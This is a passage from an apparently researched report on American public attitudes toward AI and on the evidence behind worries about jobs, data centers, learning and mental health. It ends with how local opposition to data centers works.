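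In Pew's surveys, the share of people concerned about AI grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, while the share excited about it fell from 18% to 9%. Roser correctly points out that the ratio of negative to positive views rose from about two to one to more than five to one. But the ratio makes the change look larger than it was, because halving the excited share would double the ratio even if the concerned share had stayed the same.

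In Gallup's surveys, by contrast, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, to 31%, before falling to 27%. Gallup asked about harm and Pew about feelings, so perhaps people who had started to use AI came to think better of its effects but remained uneasy about having more of it in their lives. Gallup's results show that opinion about AI can recover, but that the recovery can reverse within a year.

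In both series, opinion in 2026 is almost exactly where it was in 2023. So it is fair to call the public's wariness "lasting", at least over three years, but "growing" is accurate only for some periods and some people. Opinion didn't clearly worsen during 2026 either. The share in Annenberg's surveys who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference too small to mean much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm than good" was 55% in March and 53% in September.

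### Differences by age, party and use

Pew's overall figure stayed flat while younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, but among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%, the lowest of any age group. Gallup also found the largest recent change among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

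Worry about AI in the United States can no longer be dismissed as older people's unease with a new technology, because most adults under 30 use chatbots. Wariness may therefore not fade as older generations die, although young people's opinions can change as they age.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. In Pew's surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%, so the new gap came mostly from rising concern among Democrats.

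The gap between the parties is wider on questions closer to policy. In the autumn polls that Hendrix collected, Democrats were 22 to 27 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In three of the four polls with results by party, a majority of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

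The change of president is one likely reason for the reversal. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Joe Biden, and Democrats are more worried now, under an administration that has rejected calls for a slowdown. By February 2026, Democrats had also become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If this explanation is right, the overall level of concern may be fairly durable, while which party is more concerned depends on who holds power.

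People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of those who used it many times or almost every day. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for how much people used it.

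A single survey cannot show that people will warm to AI as they try it, because people who dislike AI may avoid using it. In the same survey, heavy users were nearly as likely as nonusers to oppose a data center in their area. Young people have also grown more negative about AI despite using it.

### How the United States compares with other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI by international standards. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was among the highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half were more concerned than excited. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 countries,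 and "more excited" was the most common in none.

The groups that worry most also differ between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In Britain, women (47%) were more likely than men (32%) to be mainly concerned. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than others. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, about twice the share among those who had heard only a little.

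The 2026 edition of the Ipsos AI Monitor covers 32 countries and asks about nervousness and excitement separately. Worldwide, the two are now almost equally common, and people often feel both. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons say that products using AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and 29% say they are excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places the United States with Britain, Canada and Australia among the more nervous countries. Most Americans described AI's present effect on society as mixed, but 35% called it negative and 10% positive. They were also more likely than people in any other country to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. Nearly half of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the countries.

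Opinion in much of Asia is very different. In the 2025 edition of the same survey, according to Stanford HAI, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous. Across all countries, 59% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Some of the contrast may come from sampling, because online surveys in emerging economies can over-represent young, urban and educated people, as Stanford HAI cautions about another international survey. But the gap is too large for sampling alone to explain.

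Trust in government varies at least as much. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. These differences make it harder to infer demand for a public role from nervousness about AI. A Singaporean who trusts the government may see little need for a public role, while an American who distrusts both the companies and the government may want one badly, or may doubt that any official procedure would be honest. The differences also mean that a worldwide vote on AI, which a strict reading of the all-affected principle would require, might well produce a more favorable result than an American vote.

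### What Americans want done about AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (61%) and Republicans (58%) said "too little". Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This is stronger evidence of public support than most survey results, because the question included a drawback.

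People are less united about what the government will do next. In another national survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, while much of the rest were unsure. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can find the present rules too weak and still doubt that Congress would write good ones.

Wanting regulation is also different from wanting a say, since a person who supports safety standards may be happy to leave them to specialists. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, a news report on the results, says that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. More trusted governments and international bodies, and the largest share, 43%, trusted independent experts. Over 70% wanted the government to have a role in regulating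 AI. These results are strong evidence against leaving decisions to the companies, but they support relying on experts at least as much as on ordinary citizens.

In a September 2026 poll, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor. Who Decides, a new nonprofit led by New York state legislator Alex Bores, sponsored the poll. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Bores co-wrote New York's law on the safety of frontier AI and then lost a race for Congress in which an AI industry group spent more than $7.6 million against him. Who Decides has raised $10 million and wants to build a shared AI agenda among groups that Democrats already trust.

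A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a cause, but this one contrasts the public with billionaires, which favors the sponsor's answer. Few people of either party would choose billionaires over "the American people". The contrast also leaves out Congress, regulators and the independent experts whom Anthropic's respondents trusted most. The poll is good evidence that voters reject control by a few rich people, but weaker evidence that they want any particular form of public control. Bores also exaggerated when he told Gioino that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI. She compared this with Annenberg's spring figure of 65% who thought the government had done too little, which is still a large majority.

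### How much people care

In the same poll, 1,502 registered voters saw a list of 13 issues, and AI came last among those they said they cared about, an awkward result for the poll's sponsor. This is the most direct measure of how much AI matters to voters in 2026, and it suggests that most people who want more control over AI would not choose a candidate for that reason.

A ranking like this probably understates AI's importance to voters a little. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may well choose the economy, and a parent worried about chatbots may choose education. The ranking also comes from a single month, when AI was in the news. Still, AI came last out of 13 issues, even though large majorities say that companies are going too fast with it.

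Other surveys measure how much attention people pay to AI and how strongly they feel about it. These are easily confused with salience, but people can have strong views about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. Annenberg found that 76% of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. Roser reports that in the October Ipsos survey, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and that 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

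Shortly before the November midterm elections, over half of voters in another poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) connected this opposition with the coming vote. But the issue matters so little to voters that there is little reason to expect it to affect how they vote. Voters would also have to see a difference between the candidates, and Ipsos found that neither party had a significant advantage with the public on AI.

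### What the public and developers expect and want

People who work at AI companies expect AI to be able to do much more in the next few years than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published, compared the company's own staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but just 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

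A survey in August covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to cover 28% of their working hours by 2030, and staff expected 75%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied American economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%.

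Despite this, people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was similarly strong in each group. So the groups seem to disagree about how capable AI will become, not about what capable AI would do to jobs. Experience with AI may partly explain the disagreement. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff are hardly typical even of people who understand AI, since they chose to work at a company that expects it to transform the world.

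These results make it hard to attribute the public's wariness to exaggerated ideas of what AI will do, since most Americans expect less from AI than its developers do and are still worried. If the developers are right about the pace of change, many people have not yet formed an opinion about changes this large, and their current answers may poorly predict how they will react.

AI experts are also more hopeful than the public about AI's effects. In 2024 Pew surveys included in Stanford HAI's report, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care.

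Better information might narrow some of these gaps, but people may also disagree with developers about which future is worth having. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) concludes from a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 adults that Americans reject even "AI gone right". The survey asked about outcomes that many in the industry regard as success. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Large majorities wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%) and opposed legal rights for AI (72%), and 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI.

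This is some of the best evidence that a public with more influence would choose differently from the companies. But it needs careful interpretation, because respondents had to imagine unfamiliar worlds from brief descriptions. A person who hears "a world without work" may picture poverty or boredom, while an AI researcher pictures abundance and free time. Teslo thinks people see the danger clearly enough and sense that they would lose the influence their labor now gives them. That is plausible, but answers to a yes-or-no question about a world without work can't show whether people object for this reason or for others.

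Blue Rose also found that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Only 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop, but those polls also offered slowing down as an answer, and most people who objected to the current pace chose it. The button question is therefore a poor measure of how many people want AI to end. Many Americans have specific hopes for AI. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, and medical research was the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help (57%) than to harm (16%).

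## The worries about jobs, environment, learning and mental health

Across its spring and summer surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI was likely to affect 13 areas of life. It scored each area by subtracting the percentage of people who expected a negative effect from the percentage who expected a positive one. Medical research scored +41, and the other 12 scored below zero. Personal privacy and data security scored lowest, at −63, with only 6% expecting a positive effect. Children's safety online scored −50, jobs −46, the accuracy of news −39 and competition with China −38. Education (−11) and government services (−7) were closer to zero.

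A score like this measures how many people expect harm, not how much harm they expect or whether they are right. The argument for wider decision-making assumes that the worries concern real stakes, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on four of them: jobs, the environment (including electricity bills), learning and mental health. Worries about privacy are harder to check against evidence, because many people object to companies collecting their data whatever happens to it afterwards.

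### Jobs

Gallup found in 2026 that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose 13 points to 75%, and only 5% thought AI would add jobs. Among people aged 45 to 59, 84% expected AI to reduce jobs.

Total employment has not fallen so far. The Budget Lab at Yale regularly compares measures of AI use with employment and unemployment, and in October 2026 it found no connection between them (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Companies also did not lay people off in large numbers because of AI (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026), although Goldman Sachs thinks the layoffs are only delayed and expects another year in which employers neither hire nor fire much. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for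 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and three times as many credited AI with a promotion (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026).

Three percent of American workers is still about five million people. The survey also can't detect the main effect economists have found, which is on hiring, because people rarely know why an employer never advertised a job.

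*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hiring. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the paper finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

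The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

The decline might still have another cause. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises this objection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that some of the trends began earlier, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's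 data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and make no claim about cause. But they point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates and overhiring probably explain part of the early decline better than they explain the continued widening.

Economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly agree that AI has had a limited effect on jobs, but they disagree about how that effect occurs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people who lose a job there take longer to find another. The Dallas Fed instead traced the fall in young people's employment to fewer of them moving straight into work from outside the labor force, as new graduates do. *Aggregate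 or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found that workers with little exposure to AI account for about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, so AI can't be the whole reason that finding work has become harder.

If AI is closing off entry-level work, new graduates should be the first to suffer, and several executives predicted that the class of 2026 would. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when it is always highest. The rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates and for young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet begun to look. This is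 a serious problem for the gloomiest accounts, but it is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a shop counts as employed even though she is missing from the exposed occupation.

Larger estimates of the damage depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research that found the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. About 700,000 of those jobs have disappeared since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The remaining shortfall is jobs that were never created, and the researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it.

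The effect is clearer in some kinds of work. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, in research listed by the San Francisco Fed, found that growth in programmer employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT appeared. On one online labor platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

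Call centers are a useful test because chatbots are good at answering customers' questions. Worldwide call center employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. That is a slow decline for an occupation that many people expected to vanish. Still, employment has fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centers grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then fell behind. Of the workers who changed jobs, 10.8% moved to better-paid work such as technical support or software, and half moved to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according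 to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

The belief that AI has already destroyed jobs on a large scale is therefore exaggerated. The fear for young people starting out in exposed occupations is sound, although nobody yet knows how much of their difficulty AI has caused. Gallup asked about the next ten years, so studies of the last four cannot show that the 79% are wrong.

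### Electricity bills, water and air

People who live near data centers worry about their electricity bills, their water and the air. *The Problem of Data Centers* covers all three concerns. It is part of a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants states and towns to restrict construction. Some of the concerns are much better supported than others.

Data centers' demand for electricity is growing. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 but just under 3% of all electricity. Their share in the United States is already above 3%. AI Now expects it to reach 12% by 2030, which is the top of the Department of Energy's range for 2028.

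The added demand from data centers can raise or lower household electricity bills. Much of a household's bill covers fixed costs, such as power lines and substations. If a data center opens where the grid has spare capacity, it pays part of those costs, and everyone else's share can fall. But bills can rise if the utility has to build new lines and power plants, or if the data center competes with other customers for scarce power.

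Both have happened. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand had grown more. But PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants for being available, and that price has risen steeply. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to data centers, and utilities pass such costs on to their customers. AI Now's statement that data centers have raised bills "across the country" is too broad, but the complaint is well founded in the PJM region.

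The future may look more like PJM than like the recent national average, because spare capacity runs out. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission found that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates, but warned that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. Regulators can prevent some of these increases. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers aren't left paying for lines nobody needs. AI Now says the industry fought such rules in Ohio and Georgia.

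Fears about water are the furthest from the evidence, at least nationally. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), the blogger Andy Masley calculates that all American data centers, most of whose work was not AI, accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. Power plants used most of that water to generate the data centers' electricity. The buildings themselves consumed about 0.04% of the national total, or roughly 3% of what American golf courses use.

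AI Now states that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people, which is several hundred times as much as the average US data center uses. Americans use about 82 gallons of water each per day at home, so 50,000 of them use about 4.1 million gallons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centers together consumed about 17.4 billion gallons on site in 2023. Divided among the 5,427 data centers in Stanford's count, that is about 8,800 gallons a day each, or the household use of about 107 people. Using the lower industry count of 4,200 data centers, it is the household use of about 140 people. The average includes many small buildings. A large new center that cools its computers by evaporating water will use far more, but a town should ask for the figure for its own project before assuming the worst.

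Critics of Masley's argument answer that a national average doesn't show the effect on local water supplies. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the public learned this only after a legal fight over whether the figures were a trade secret. Water use also matters more in a desert than beside a large river, and data centers often need the most cooling in the hottest weeks, when supplies are lowest. Masley replies that he has found no place where a running data center left households short of water. That is a reasonable test of harm so far, but it is less help to a town deciding whether to commit a large part of its supply for decades. Operators can choose cooling systems that need very little water, though these generally use more electricity.

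Air pollution has received less attention than water and probably deserves more. Data centers keep diesel generators for emergencies, and some companies that can't get a grid connection fast enough now burn natural gas on site. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI operated as many as 35 gas turbines beside the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown without adequate permits or pollution controls, according to the AI Now Institute. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. Air tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, which turbine exhaust helps to form. Nobody has shown how many people the turbines made ill. The residents still had good reason to complain, because a permit is meant to establish the risk before the turbines start running.

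AI Now also cites estimates that by 2030 air pollution from data centers could cause 600,000 asthma cases and 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States. The estimates come from Yuelin Han and colleagues' *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), which counted episodes of asthma symptoms, not people who newly develop asthma. They are model projections that depend heavily on how fast data centers grow and how much of their power comes from coal and gas. They suggest that the larger risk comes from distant power plants, which would produce most of the pollution and affect people who have no data center nearby to protest against.

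### Learning

Parents and teachers fear that students who let a chatbot do their schoolwork won't learn to do it themselves. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the share of a year earlier. Yet education was one of the least negative areas in Annenberg's ratings. Gallup also found that the share who think AI does better than people at helping students with homework or studying rose from 26% in 2023 to 29% in 2026. The share didn't rise for any other task in the poll.

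Randomized trials can answer much of this question. Researchers can give AI to some students and not to others, then test everyone without it. Testing without AI is essential because students with a chatbot will usually produce better homework, which doesn't show what they have learned.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics in four sessions. One group had only notes and textbooks. A second had a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had the same model set up as a tutor, with instructions to give hints that teachers had prepared and not to reveal the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot group scored 48% higher than students without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. Everyone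 then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as those students.

Many of the students with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for the solutions, and they did not realize they had learned less. The tutor removed this harm, but students' greater success in practice brought no measurable gain in the exam.

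Adults who want to learn can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so the result went against the company's commercial interest.

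Other trials found that AI can teach very well. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared physics lessons taught in class with the same lessons taught at home by an AI tutor. Each of the 194 Harvard undergraduates in the study had one lesson each way. The instructors had designed the tutor and built in worked solutions to keep it accurate. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the tests came directly after the lessons, so they don't measure how much the students remembered at the end of term, and Harvard students are unusually good at working alone.

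A World Bank trial in Nigeria studied much less privileged students. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a six-week after-school program in which secondary-school students practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the program, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But the other students had no extra lessons, so some or all of the gain may have come from the six extra weeks of teaching rather than from the AI.

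AI can also help students indirectly. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren, Rose Wang and colleagues gave human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to ask next. Children whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor was among the lower rated.

These results conflict less than they appear to. In the trials with good results, a teacher or a careful designer made sure that students still had to do the thinking, while in those with bad results, people had an ordinary assistant and were free to take the answer. The fear is therefore justified for the way many students use chatbots at home, but exaggerated as a claim about AI in education generally. None of these trials followed students for years, so the effect of growing up with a chatbot that can do every assignment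 remains unknown. The widely reported *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. But it had 54 participants, only 18 of whom returned for the final session, so it can't establish the long-term effect either.

### Mental health

The mental health worry is that people, especially teenagers, will become attached to chatbots, withdraw from friends and family, or get dangerous responses when in distress. Companion chatbots are programs designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had talked with one about something important or serious instead of with a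 person. But 80% of users spent more time with their real friends than with companions, and many had tried them out of curiosity or for entertainment, so the 72% figure is a poor measure of how many teenagers depend on chatbots.

Experiments with adults have had mixed results, partly depending on how long they lasted. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The longest study in that paper lasted a week. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal or impersonal topics, but these differences mattered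 fairly little. The people who chose to use the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

That last result doesn't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk to chatbots more, because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Both may be true. The trial also can't show whether four weeks without ChatGPT would have been better, because every participant used it.

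Chatbots can improve mental health when clinicians design and supervise them. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on examples of therapy, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). The 210 adults in the trial had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among participants with depression who used Therabot, considerably more than among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Teenagers who confide in characters on entertainment apps have no such protection, so the trial is weak evidence that ordinary companion chatbots are safe.

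The most serious evidence of harm comes from individual cases, several of which led to lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its usage rules and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than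 100 times.

A settlement does not establish cause, and young people in despair have usually had several troubles at once. OpenAI still introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI went further that November by stopping people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Both changes came after lawsuits and bad publicity, though Character.AI could have made its change at any time before.

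In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With over 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with so many users would reach many people in crisis, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. But with so many people in crisis using a chatbot, a small flaw in how it responds to them can affect thousands.

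Researchers don't yet know whether chatbots worsen the average teenager's mental health, because the good trials were short and studied adults. But there is enough evidence that chatbots can endanger a vulnerable minority to justify precautions now, and parents have reason to want products that respond safely to a child in crisis whatever the average effect is.

### What more evidence could settle

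Further research could resolve many of these disputes. A monitor beside a turbine can measure what people are breathing, a utility commission can work out whether a data center's payments cover the cost of the power lines built for it, and a trial lasting a school year could test whether an AI tutor helps students learn. Finding the cause of young workers' difficulties will take longer, because firms that adopt AI differ in many other ways from firms that don't. Some facts are missing only because companies keep them private, as Google's water use in The Dalles was.

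Even with all of these facts, people would still disagree about some of the choices. Irwin and Brown report the view of Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy. He argues that if AI reduces the demand for workers, the government should aim to keep everyone employed, for instance in caregiving and education, rather than rely on cash payments to those who lose their jobs. An employment study can't settle which policy is better, because that depends on whether a job is valuable for more than its pay. Similarly, if a trial showed that companion chatbots do teenagers no harm on average, a parent could still think it wrong for a company to sell a child an artificial friend.

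Much of the rest concerns who gains and who loses. A data center can help a state's economy while harming the family next to its generators, and AI can raise a company's output while eliminating entry-level jobs. Tax breaks raise the same question. Texas gave up more than $1 billion in revenue to data centers in 2025, according to figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited by the AI Now Institute. Whether that was a good bargain depends partly on what the state would otherwise have done with the money and for whom. Economists can estimate the gains and losses, but they have no special authority to decide whose losses are acceptable. The case for giving the public a say is stronger on these questions than on the effects of turbine exhaust, where residents mainly need accurate measurements and someone with the power to act on them.

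## How local opposition to data centers works and what it has stopped

A data center needs approval from several public bodies, and residents can intervene in most of these decisions. Before it rezones a site, a council can reject a project for almost any land-use reason. Once officials have issued permits, opponents usually have to find a legal mistake to stop the project.

### From land option to permit

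Developers usually secure land first, often with an option, a contract that gives them the right to buy it at an agreed price by a set date. If the local government refuses the project, the developer loses the option fee and can try another town. Developers may also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from revealing the company's name or plans during negotiations. Residents can do little at this stage except request public records and watch for unusual land sales. Many don't know there is anything to look for, which was the case for a year in Hermantown, Minnesota.

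If the zoning doesn't allow a data center, the developer applies for a rezoning, and sometimes first for a change to the comprehensive plan, the document that guides a county's land use. Both require public hearings. Officials don't have to follow the testimony, but they can see from a packed room that many voters are angry. The government must also advertise each hearing as the law requires, and a mistake in the notice can give opponents grounds to sue. In some places, residents can force a public vote on the rezoning itself.

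The project also needs electricity and water. Where a state commission reviews the electricity contract, opponents can ask to join the case as formal parties, though they will probably need a lawyer. Most states appoint their commissioners, but Georgia elects them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that anger over utility bills helped change the majority on Georgia's commission. Where a city runs the water system, its council has to approve any expansion, so residents can also object at a council meeting.

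Opponents also target tax breaks. Many states exempt a data center's computers from sales tax, and cities may offer tax increment financing, in which the city pays for roads and pipes and recovers the money from the higher property taxes on the finished site. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring a public vote on any such arrangement over $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A company that loses a tax break can still build, but it may find another town cheaper.

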